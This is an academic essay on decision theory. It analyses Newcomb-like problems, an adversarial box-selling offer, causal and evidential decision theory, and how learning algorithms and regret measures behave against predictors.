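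To save his money, the buyer would have to judge policies from a time before the prediction, and it is hard to say which time. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a rule that uses a time just before the first decision in the scenario. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Because of the peppermint, she judges her policies from Thursday or earlier, before the scan, and under the rule she should take one box. Without the peppermint, her first decision comes on Saturday, and she should take both. A causalist may well find it unacceptable that her choice should depend on a peppermint. A buyer of boxes who followed the rule would likewise decline on Tuesday if he had a peppermint to consider on Saturday, and would buy otherwise.

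Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a second difficulty by letting the buyer's wife make the decision on Monday. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays $0.20 to keep her husband away from the boxes. The family loses the same amount as the single buyer did, but nobody has been inconsistent over time. Oesterheld and Conitzer can't say what policy-CDT should recommend here, because policy-CDT coordinates the decisions of only one person.

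Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares several ways to specify the earlier time. Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time, but he didn't say which time. Edward McClennen tied it to an actual resolution, so an agent who resolves before the scan to take one box should stick to that resolution afterwards. This avoids the peppermint problem, but it doesn't help anyone who first hears of the predictor after the scan, and a buyer who learns of the seller on Monday has made no resolution and buys.

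Meacham's solution, cohesive decision theory, uses a hypothetical commitment. The agent should follow the strategy that would have maximised

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w).

CS is a comprehensive strategy, which specifies an act for every possible decision problem. The function ic gives the agent's initial probabilities, perhaps those she should have before she has any evidence, and u(w) is the utility of a possible world w. The colon can be read causally or evidentially. Schwarz groups this theory with Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory. In all three theories, the agent chooses an act by asking whether agents who do well are disposed to perform it.

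A peppermint can't change the starting point here, but Greene finds another problem. He rejects the evidential reading because following it leads to bad choices when a common cause produces both an act and a disease. On the causal reading, the best strategy depends on whether the predictor has already made the prediction, and an agent without any evidence doesn't know whether that has happened. In Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor, she should commit to one-boxing only if she thinks the probability that she is early enough to influence the prediction is above 0.001.

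For the Adversarial Offer the threshold is much higher. Let e be the buyer's initial probability that the prediction is still to come. Buying predictably is worth −$0.25 if it is and, with even beliefs about the boxes, +$0.50 if it isn't. Declining is worth $0 in both cases, so he should decline only if

−0.25e + 0.50(1 − e) < 0,

which means that e must be above 2/3. Greene doubts that a person without evidence would have any definite probability of this kind.

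Meacham also admits that cohesive theories give strange advice to people who won't follow it. An alcoholic who expects to drink if she goes to a bar should stay at home. But a cohesive theory compares strategies as if she would carry them out, and the best of them is "go to the bar and don't drink". Similarly, a buyer who used such a theory on Monday might let the sale go ahead because the best strategy is to decline on Tuesday, even if he knew he would buy on Tuesday.

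### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

The causalist who turned himself into a decliner before an inspection faces the boxes the next day. He is fairly sure that both are full and could buy one for $1, but he walks away because of the disposition he gave himself. He and his critics agree that he was right to acquire that disposition but disagree about whether he is right to act on it now.

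On the orthodox view, a causalist should commit himself to one box before the predictor examines him, and should even pay to do so if necessary, but should take both boxes if he is still free to choose afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* among the works that discuss this kind of commitment. Joyce's own version of Newcomb's problem, which Greene quotes, makes the second judgement easy to understand. The predictor offers you a $1,000 bill on Monday. The $1,000,000 has either been in your bank account since Friday or not, and refusing the bill won't change your balance.

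Gauthier thinks the orthodox view is wrong to judge forming an intention separately from carrying it out. As MacIntosh (1991) describes the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, if forming an intention maximises expected utility, then both forming it and carrying it out are rational. In the harvest story, the farmer needs to give his neighbour a sincere assurance, which he can't do if he believes he will have sufficient reason to break it. An opponent might suggest that he make himself irrational for the occasion. Gauthier replies that we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on a person's life, including the options they open up, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating supports it. Returning the neighbour's help is then rational, even though the farmer would be better off at that moment leaving for Florida.

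By 1994 Gauthier had added a restriction to deal with foolish promises. The agent should keep an assurance only if he expects keeping it to leave him better off than if he had never given one. A buyer who becomes disposed to decline passes the same test, because declining leaves him with $0 and without the change he would have expected to lose $0.25. If he had paid $0.40 for the change, he would fail the test and could go back to buying. Gauthier concedes that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will make one's life go as well as possible, because people deliberate from different points in time.

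Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, defends the orthodox answer by distinguishing two kinds of game. In behaviour games, such as Newcomb's problem, the prize depends on a prediction of what the player will do, while in disposition games it depends on what the player is disposed to do. His example of a disposition game is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a host pays someone for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not she later drinks it. Barnes argues that an orthodox player can deliberately acquire the required disposition, as a weakness of will that he controls, while still regarding the act as irrational. Barnes concludes that this player does much better than Gauthier's agent in disposition games, because he sometimes overcomes the disposition once it has won him the prize, but grants that Gauthier's agent does marginally better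 in behaviour games.

The seller of boxes could be predicting either the buyer's disposition or his actual purchases. If she fills both boxes for anyone with a strong tendency to decline, a buyer whose tendency fails in one round out of four makes $0.50 a round, while Gauthier's agent always declines and makes nothing. But if she predicts the purchases themselves, lapses no longer make money, because she expects them and leaves the chosen box empty three times out of four. The orthodox buyer then needs a disposition to decline that never fails. With it he ends up with $0, the same as Gauthier's agent, though he thinks each refusal is a mistake.

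The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* supports the orthodox side with objections from Derek Parfit. It describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low minimum. It would be good to fall below the minimum, but that doesn't make muddled thinking rational, so a disposition can be worth having without justifying the acts it leads to. Greene would exclude this example as a test of decision theories, because the demon responds to rationality itself, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to the predicted choice of boxes. The seller is like Newcomb's predictor and cares only about what the buyer will buy. Greene's restriction therefore prevents the demon example from undermining the comparison of buyers' earnings, but it doesn't by itself establish Gauthier's inference that an act is rational because it comes from a good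 disposition.

Greene thinks the disagreement is about what to vary in an imagined experiment. If we hold the seller's prediction fixed and vary only the buyer's act, buying a box that is probably full does better than declining. If we instead go back to when the buyer could adopt a decision theory and vary the theory, agents who decline do better than agents who predictably buy, because their theories affect what the seller predicts. Greene prefers the second experiment because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a hindrance. On this approach, if the seller makes all thousand predictions before round one, the buyer should decline in every round, as long as he could have adopted a different theory before she examined him. An orthodox causalist who missed that chance keeps buying. If the seller made her predictions before the buyer was born, the second experiment tests whatever process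 produced him rather than his rationality.

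## Learning algorithms that face the same offer again and again

Unlike the buyers discussed so far, who worked out what to do from a description of the seller, a learning algorithm can start without one. It tries the available acts, records the payoffs and shifts towards the acts that have had the highest payoffs. Whether it keeps buying boxes depends on which payoffs it records.

### Ten rounds with two learners

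Suppose the buyer can open the boxes after every round. A payoff learner records only what it received, so it scores each act by its average result in the rounds when it chose that act. It tries B1, B2 and declining once each. After that it takes the act with the highest score, and declines if declining ties for first.

A hindsight learner opens both boxes every time and adds what each would have paid to that box's running total. It buys B1 first, then whichever box has the higher total, or B1 if the totals are equal. It would decline to buy either box if both totals fell below zero.

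The table shows the two learners against a seller who predicts wrongly in rounds 2 and 6. As before, if a learner buys a box in a round where she is wrong, she had predicted it would buy the other box.

| Round | Seller | Payoff learner | Result | Hindsight learner | Result | B1 total in hindsight | B2 total in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Buys B1 | −$1 | Buys B1 | −$1 | −$1 | +$2 |
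| 2 | Wrong | Buys B2 | +$2 | Buys B2 | +$2 | −$2 | +$4 |
| 3 | Right | Declines | $0 | Buys B2 | −$1 | $0 | +$3 |
| 4 | Right | Buys B2 | −$1 | Buys B2 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| 5 | Right | Buys B2 | −$1 | Buys B1 | −$1 | +$1 | +$4 |
| 6 | Wrong | Declines | $0 | Buys B2 | +$2 | $0 | +$6 |
| 7 | Right | Declines | $0 | Buys B2 | −$1 | +$2 | +$5 |
| 8 | Right | Declines | $0 | Buys B2 | −$1 | +$4 | +$4 |
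| 9 | Right | Declines | $0 | Buys B1 | −$1 | +$3 | +$6 |
| 10 | Right | Declines | $0 | Buys B2 | −$1 | +$5 | +$5 |

The payoff learner loses $1 in total and has stopped buying by the end. The hindsight learner loses $4, although its record shows that buying either box every time would have made $5.

Against a seller who is 75% accurate, the payoff learner is practically certain to stop buying eventually. It stops buying a box once its purchases of that box no longer show a profit, so it can lose at most $1 on each box and $2 in total. On average it makes six purchases and loses $1.50.

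The hindsight learner never stops buying, because one of the boxes always has a higher hindsight total than declining, which stays at zero. At most one box in each pair is empty, so the two boxes' totals together grow by at least $1 a round, and the higher one is always at least 50 cents per round played.

Over a long series, the two learners track the two averages from the thousand boxes, −$0.25 and +$0.50. A seller who knows the hindsight learner's rule can predict its choices with more than 75% accuracy. If she is always right, the learner alternates between B1 and B2 and loses $1 every round, while each box's average in hindsight stays near +$0.50.

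However, the payoff learner gives up too easily. Against a seller who guesses, each purchase gains $0.50 on average, yet there is about a 48% chance that early losses make the learner decline forever. The usual remedy is exploration, or occasionally choosing at random. Ten exploratory purchases in a thousand rounds would cost about $2.50 against the original seller, if she predicts even those purchases with 75% accuracy.

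### Fictitious play and regret

The hindsight learner's rule is a form of fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. A player using it assumes that the opponent will choose each act as often as in the past, and makes the best reply to those frequencies. If the seller has predicted B1 in a fraction f of the rounds, buying B1 every time against those predictions would have earned an average of 2 − 3f per round, so buying the box with the higher total is the best reply to her past predictions. In the ten rounds above she predicted each box five times. The learner has these frequencies right, but that doesn't help it, because her predictions follow its choices from round to round.

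Researchers who study learning in games often judge a learner by its regret. External regret is what the best single act would have earned, if repeated in every round against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. After ten rounds the hindsight learner's external regret is $5 − (−$4) = $9. The payoff learner's is $15, because the seller filled most of the boxes while this learner was declining, so buying the better box every time would have made $14. By this measure the payoff learner did worse, even though it stopped losing money.

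Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object to external regret on similar grounds. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward and regret are

reward: 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4

regret: p²/4

The agent's earnings and regret both rise with p, the probability that it takes one box. An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes both earns 1/4 and has no regret. The policy that minimises regret is therefore the one that earns least.

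A causalist won't find this absurd, since two-boxers have always said that one-boxers pass up money they could have taken. But a causalist can't use regret to defend predictable buying either, because the usual standard, Hannan consistency, requires average regret per round to approach zero, and the buyer's stays at $0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no learner can guarantee Hannan consistency in this kind of offer unless it can randomise independently of the seller.

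Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition of regret is inadequate when the opponent adapts to the learner. Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's result with what it would have earned by acting differently from the start, including the opponent's changed responses. Suppose the seller works from the record, and would have predicted a learner that stuck to one act with her usual accuracy. In the long run the two measures then give:

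| What the learner does | Result per round | External regret | Policy regret against fixed acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys predictably | −$0.25 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Declines | $0 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Tosses an unpredictable coin | +$0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |

Policy regret ranks the decliner above the buyer only because this seller responds to earlier acts, and a causalist who plans ahead would also count those responses. The seller who fills a thousand pairs of boxes on Sunday is what *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) calls an oblivious adversary, one with no memory of the learner's acts. Against such an opponent, external regret is meaningful and agrees with policy regret. Both measures rank the buyer above the decliner, so a causalist who accepts policy regret has no new reason to stop buying.

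Low policy regret is hard to achieve even when the opponent does respond. Arora and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee it against an opponent with unlimited memory. For instance, a seller might stop filling boxes for anyone who bought B1 in round one, and no learner could discover this in time. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can repeat each act for a block of rounds longer than that memory and compare the average results of whole blocks.

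If the seller expects the buyer to repeat his last choice, a learner that buys B1 for a block of ten rounds finds it empty at least nine times and therefore earns at most −$0.70 a round. It earns $0 in a block of declining, so it learns to decline. A buyer who alternates between the boxes earns $2 a round from the same seller, but a learner that compares only fixed acts will never discover this.

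In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2018 paper for comparing the learner only with fixed acts. Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players who minimise external regret both end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round each. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each, yet their external regret keeps growing. The measure Liu and colleagues propose also allows comparison with strategies that react to the history of play, such as alternating between boxes. It requires limits on memory, because otherwise regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

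### Doing what has worked before

The payoff learner follows what psychologists call the law of effect, repeating actions that led to high rewards in similar situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent who applies this rule to a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up choosing as EDT recommends. He calls the result trivial to prove. For the boxes, it follows because the average payoff of past purchases approaches the expected payoff given a purchase, which is the quantity an evidentialist maximises.

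Oesterheld starts from the premise that nobody can test a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The Adversarial Offer comes closer to allowing a test than most cases, because the buyer can open the box he didn't buy. If he is sure that his choice didn't affect the contents, he then knows what that box would have paid. The hindsight learner uses this information, which is correct, but the payoff learner keeps its money by ignoring it.

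Natural selection can produce the same result without anybody learning. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match predictors with people whose type the predictors can observe. People who take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities take one box, while those who ignore it take both. They find that evolution favours the one-boxers, and their causal analysis shows that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

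The same would happen to buyers whose type the seller can observe. If each buyer's number of offspring were proportional to $10 plus his gain or loss for the round, predictable buyers would leave 2.5% fewer offspring than decliners in each generation, and would shrink from half the population to about 7% after a hundred generations. A causalist can accept this because the seller's response to a type is an effect of that type, and he already agrees that decliners do better when the seller inspects buyers first.

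Oesterheld and colleagues go further and build a theory of rational choice on realised payoffs. They use a simplified offer with two options. The safe option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes it always gets 0. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its own program would face a contradiction, because whichever option it foresaw itself taking, the other would be better.

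Their agent therefore learns from a list of hypotheses. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent states its own estimate of what it will receive. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards, on average, in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and has grounds to reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

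One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2. That promise always holds, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must estimate at least 1/2 from some round onwards. Since the estimates can't stay above the rewards, the agent must also receive at least 1/2 on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent plays safe approaches 100%.

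The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but never stops. In one of the paper's examples, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the safe hypothesis comes first, all the others together can afford only about 10 losing choices in the first thousand rounds, and about 19 in the first million.

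If an efficiently identifiable option always guarantees a certain payoff, this agent learns to earn at least that much on average. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this result as immunity to schemes for extracting money. Declining guarantees $0 in the Adversarial Offer, so once payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem applies and the agent's average loss approaches zero, though it may still lose some money early on.

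Their framework defines an option's reward only if the agent takes it. This omits what matters to a causalist, who thinks he can know what the other box would have paid. The theorem shows that an agent can avoid the loss without that knowledge, but not that the knowledge is irrelevant to a rational choice.

### A seller who reads the learner's policy

So far the seller has predicted each act with a fixed accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each act. In one example, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in its self-driving cars on random days and finds that careful driving works better. Once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of the cars, and careful driving becomes slower than it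 was in the test.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners. Like the payoff learner, these keep a score for each act, move it towards the rewards that follow, and mostly choose the act with the highest score. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking only that box, and the other box always holds 5. If the learner takes one box 90% of the time, its scores approach 9 for taking one box and 14 for taking both. As it shifts towards taking both, the opaque box becomes less likely to hold 10, but the score for taking both stays 5 higher. The learner ends up earning 5 a round when it could have earned 10.

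The same learner does the opposite if the predictor foresees each act with 90% accuracy, including acts the learner chooses at random. Taking one box then pays 9 on average and taking both pays 6, so the learner learns to take one. Bell and colleagues remark that this version, in which the agent can't randomise unpredictably, is an ordinary learning problem. They think their own version is more realistic for computer programs, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly and somebody with the source code can know the probabilities.

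This explains how the same kind of learner can match EDT in Oesterheld's result and CDT here. When the predictor's accuracy is fixed, taking one box is evidence about this round's prediction. When the predictor reads only the policy, the learner's choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, because the policy's probabilities are the same whichever act the learner picks. The learner then scores both acts against the same mixture of full and empty boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

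Bell and colleagues' main theorem covers every value-based learner whose scores become accurate and which ends up choosing only the acts that score best. If such a learner's policy converges, the final policy is ratifiable, meaning that its acts are all best given that the learner follows it. If some other act were better under the final policy, the scores would eventually reflect this and the learner would change its policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy.

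The theorem assumes that the learner never stops exploring. If it stops, the acts it still takes must score equally well, but an act it has given up could be better. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this weaker condition, including always taking one box.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy, even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the two cities. The ε-greedy learner, a common type, takes the best-scoring act except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it explores. It never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge. It stays in one city until that city's score drops, then moves to the other.

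A softmax learner can mix. It chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the best act. Bell and colleagues tested it in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0 and escaping him pays 10 in either city. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability a, the cities are worth

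Damascus: 10a

Aleppo: 10 − 5a

These are equal at a = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, worth about 6.67 a round.

In the simulations, the temperature in round n was n raised to the power −α, so a larger α means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the learner's score for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. A learner that always went to Aleppo would end with a score of 5, so this threshold separates mixing from getting stuck. The learner reliably found the right mixture if it cooled slowly enough. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α that was a multiple of 0.025. Between 0.5 and 0.55, where the curve of success rate against α had an unexpected kink, they ran 510,000 at each multiple of 0.005, which convinced them that the kink was real.

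Lowering a softmax learner's temperature slowly doesn't always make its policy converge. In the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of three acts, but a softmax learner close to that mixture tends to drift away from it. It can be proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent plays each act with the same probability as the learner. Always playing rock would draw every round and score 0, whereas the only ratifiable policy, an even mixture, loses an average of 3 per round. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time swung from one act to another, and the swings grew longer. The share of rounds in which it had played rock didn't settle either, though Bell and colleagues haven't proved that it never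 does.

If the share of rounds in which an ε-greedy learner takes each act settles, then all acts with a positive share provably pay the same amount when the learner takes them all the time. An act's share can also fall to zero if the act pays badly once the learner adopts it, even though it looks attractive whenever the learner tries it.

### The offer under both readings

If the seller predicts every act with 75% accuracy, including exploratory ones, the Adversarial Offer is an ordinary learning problem. Buying loses $0.25 on average and declining loses nothing, so a value-based learner that explores enough ends up declining except when it explores.

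Now suppose that the seller runs a copy of the learner's program with different random numbers and writes down what the copy does. She then knows the learner's probabilities but not its actual choice. If the learner buys B1 with probability x, B1 is empty with probability x and a purchase is worth

3(1 − x) − 1 = 2 − 3x.

Always buying B1 loses $1 a round, when buying B2 instead would earn $2. The same is true with the boxes swapped. Always declining earns nothing, when buying either box would earn $2. The only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, which earns $0.50 a round.

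A softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly could settle on this mixture, because buying one box more often lowers its score and favours the other, but an ε-greedy learner can't. Suppose an ε-greedy learner is declining and explores 1% of the time. An exploratory purchase nearly always finds a full box and gains $2, which lifts that box's score above zero. The learner then buys the same box on purpose, which the seller now expects. After about two losses of $1, the score is back at zero and the learner declines again. Over a thousand rounds it makes roughly thirty purchases and about breaks even. If it explores less and less often but never stops, the share of rounds in which it declines approaches 100%, though it still buys occasionally.

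Neither learner finds the best policy, which is to buy B1, buy B2 and decline, each a third of the time. Buying either box then gains $1 on average, so the policy earns about $0.67 a round. If the learner declines in some rounds, the seller fills both boxes more often, and the learner gains more from this than it loses by buying nothing in those rounds. But a value-based learner can't stay at this policy, because it stops declining when buying earns $1 and declining earns $0.

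Under either reading, a learner that scores acts by the payoffs it actually receives and keeps exploring avoids the steady loss. The ten-round hindsight learner is deterministic, and it loses $1 a round to a seller who runs a copy of it.

### An agent that scores whole policies

The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built avoids the value-based learner's mistake in Newcomb's problem because it compares policies instead of acts. Their predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box and, if its accuracy is α, predicts one-boxing with probability

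p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor predicts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes, while the predictions of a predictor with 50% accuracy don't depend on the agent. Suppose the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the other box always contains $1. Raising the probability of one-boxing, p, from 0 to 1 then adds an expected 10(2α − 1) dollars from the opaque box, where α is the predictor's accuracy, and gives up the $1. The gain exceeds the loss when α is above 0.55, which is the threshold the agent observed. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average.

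A value-based learner in the same setting would end up taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because taking both always pays $1 more than taking one under a given policy. Against a perfect predictor, it would earn $1 a round, while the infra-Bayesian agent would earn $10. According to Aryal and colleagues, the infra-Bayesian approach also finds the best policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus. If the agent were given a description of the policy-reading seller, it should also find the mixture worth $0.67, or come close to it, because it searches a grid of possible policies.

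It would need that description, though. In the Newcomb test, Aryal and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 episodes, but the agent started with all the facts and its beliefs never changed.

Their other experiments include one in which the agent shouldn't learn and one in which it does. In the first, an unknown and possibly hostile process resets the chance of a reward from each of two levers at every step, keeping it between 30% and 70% for the first lever and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always pulls the second lever, whose worst case is better, and wouldn't switch even if the first had produced more rewards for a long time. To keep declining after seeing fifty pairs of full boxes, the decliner would likewise have to disregard what it has seen.

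In the other experiment, one lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a risky world the better lever occasionally produces a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever is better while preparing for a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, a catastrophe occurred in 4% of its runs, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian learner that initially assigned risky worlds a probability of 1%. When 99% of worlds were safe, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary learner with accurate starting beliefs. Similarly, a buyer who never trusts a profitable-looking box misses out on profit if the seller turns out to be guessing.

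### Whether the learner was ever a causalist

The payoff learner never used CDT, so it doesn't abandon the theory when it stops buying. It has no beliefs about what is in the boxes or what its purchases cause. Its formula for updating scores doesn't commit it to either CDT or EDT, because its behaviour agrees with EDT when the seller predicts acts at a fixed accuracy, and with CDT in Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads its policy.

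An agent's behaviour also depends on how its rewards are set. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. If the overseer looks at what actually happened, such as how much money the agent made, the agent's own decision theory determines its behaviour. But if the overseer sees only the act and estimates its value, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does.

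Oesterheld analyses single decisions and assumes that the agent has already formed its beliefs, but the idea also applies to the payoff learner. If a causalist accountant never opens the boxes and credits every purchase with its causal expected value of +$0.50, the learner still averages only the rewards it receives, so it keeps buying while its owner loses $0.25 a round. An evidentialist accountant would credit each purchase with −$0.25, and the learner would stop buying. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes the reinforcement learning algorithms in use.

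A causalist could design his own learner, such as the hindsight learner, which estimates what each box contains whether or not it buys that box. If the learner can't see inside the box it leaves, it can explore by letting an unpredictable coin choose in some rounds, and estimate profits from those rounds alone. When one box in each pair is full, purchases in those rounds earn about $0.50 on average. The learner therefore keeps buying in all the other rounds, where the seller can foresee its choice, and loses money.

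The philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University* makes fun of a causalist in a similar position. Causey, who teaches an advanced course on CDT, gets shocks from putting his fingers into a special kind of electrical outlet. He considers the children, animals and first-year students who keep their fingers out largely irrational. He recently discovered that the outlets one floor up are ordinary, and he no longer puts his fingers in those. Experience has taught him only which outlets are special, whereas an animal that avoids whatever has hurt it would stay away from both kinds.

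A causalist who knows how the predictions work can't adopt the animal's rule and call it CDT, for the same reason that he can't accept the arrows an ACDT agent adds. He has a causal reason to make himself a payoff learner before the seller inspects him, just as he has one to become a decliner, but not after her last inspection.

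## Repeated games in which causalists or evidentialists end up poorer

A learner that averages its own payoffs stops buying boxes, and critics of CDT think a person should likewise learn from repeated losses to stop. They assume that a way of choosing is irrational if it foreseeably leaves people poorer in the long run. Philosophers have tested this assumption on other repeated games, including some in which the evidentialist ends up poorer.

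### Average returns in Newcomb's problem

Suppose many people play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Their average returns are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Over a hundred rounds, a one-boxer can expect $99 million and a two-boxer $1.1 million.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, use average returns to argue against CDT. Weatherson (2024) quotes their argument in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*. They argue that everyone can see that one-boxing has the higher average return, so CDT is committed to the option that foreseeably does worse. They conclude that if everyone knows the strategy CDT rejects will do better on average, it is rational to play that strategy.

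The argument gets its name from a taunt that Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, attributes to one-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replies that two-boxers never had the choice of a million.

We can see what this reply relies on by sorting the players by what was in the opaque box. With 1,000 players of each kind and a typical number of errors, the results are:

| Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
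|---|---|---|
| Full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |

In each row, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The two-boxers' overall average is lower because nearly all of them had an empty box. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks that only comparisons within a row matter, because only players in the same row face the same choice. He points out that people who fly first class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to get rich. Ahmed, whose book Schwarz is discussing, agrees that two-boxing is better given what is in the box, but thinks this "looks beside the point".

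Wells supports the causalist with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone she judges to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed players happen to take one box and green-eyed players take both, the one-boxers get rich but forgo $1,000 every month. Wells infers that wealth is a sign of rational choice only if everyone had the same opportunities.

Wells notes a weakness in the analogy. A player knows the colour of her own eyes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Bluecomb therefore proves that higher average wealth isn't enough to make a choice rational, but wealth could still be relevant when the choice itself is evidence about the player's opportunities.

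People also disagree about what counts as an opportunity. Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) compares the two-boxer with the agent in a Frankfurt case, an example from the free will debate. In such a case, somebody stands ready to make the agent choose a certain way but never has to intervene, because the agent chooses that way anyway. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of which opportunities this agent lacks can't also use Lewis's reply.

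### Did the buyer of boxes get worse offers?

Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise James Joyce's version of the reply as the claim that CDT makes the best of the agent's situation. The two-boxer does this in every round by taking all the money in front of him, but the buyer in the Adversarial Offer does not, because he averages −$0.25 when he could have had $0 by declining.

But the decliner does face better boxes. The seller usually foresees that she will decline and fills both. Under the earlier assumptions about the seller's errors, the decliner's two boxes hold an average of $5.25, compared with $3 for the buyer's. To find out whether this explains the difference in their results, we can sort 1,000 buyers and 1,000 decliners by what the boxes contained:

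| Full boxes | Buyers | Their average result | Decliners | Their result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 only | 500 | −$0.25 | 125 | $0 |
| B1 only | 500 | −$0.25 | 125 | $0 |
| Both | 0 | – | 750 | $0 |

Most decliners are in the last row, where the boxes are full, but they take nothing and end up with $0 like the other decliners. In the first two rows, where buyers and decliners face the same boxes, the buyers do worse. Comparing agents who face the same boxes, which supported the two-boxer, therefore counts against the buyer.

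A causalist can answer that the buyer lost money because he usually bought the wrong box, not because he bought at all. As in the series of a thousand boxes, someone who always bought the same box would have averaged a gain of $0.50. That answer is true, but it is a different excuse from Lewis's, because this buyer had good options and predictably missed them.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* gives another causalist answer to the taunt in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, not how much they have. By this standard, two-boxing creates $1,000 a round. The standard doesn't seem to help the buyer, though, because he is $0.25 a round worse off than if he had declined and $1.50 worse off than if he had bought the other box.

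### Yankees versus Red Sox

Arntzenius answered the taunt with a game in which he thought the evidentialist would end up poorer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game a bettor must accept one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games' results tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

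| Announcement | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| She will win | +$1 | +$2 |
| She will lose | −$2 | −$1 |

An evidentialist bets on the Red Sox after either announcement, because that bet pays $1 more in both rows. A causalist considers who will win the game, which his bet can't affect. If he gives the Yankees a 90% chance, he bets on them. The averages per game are

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

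Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70

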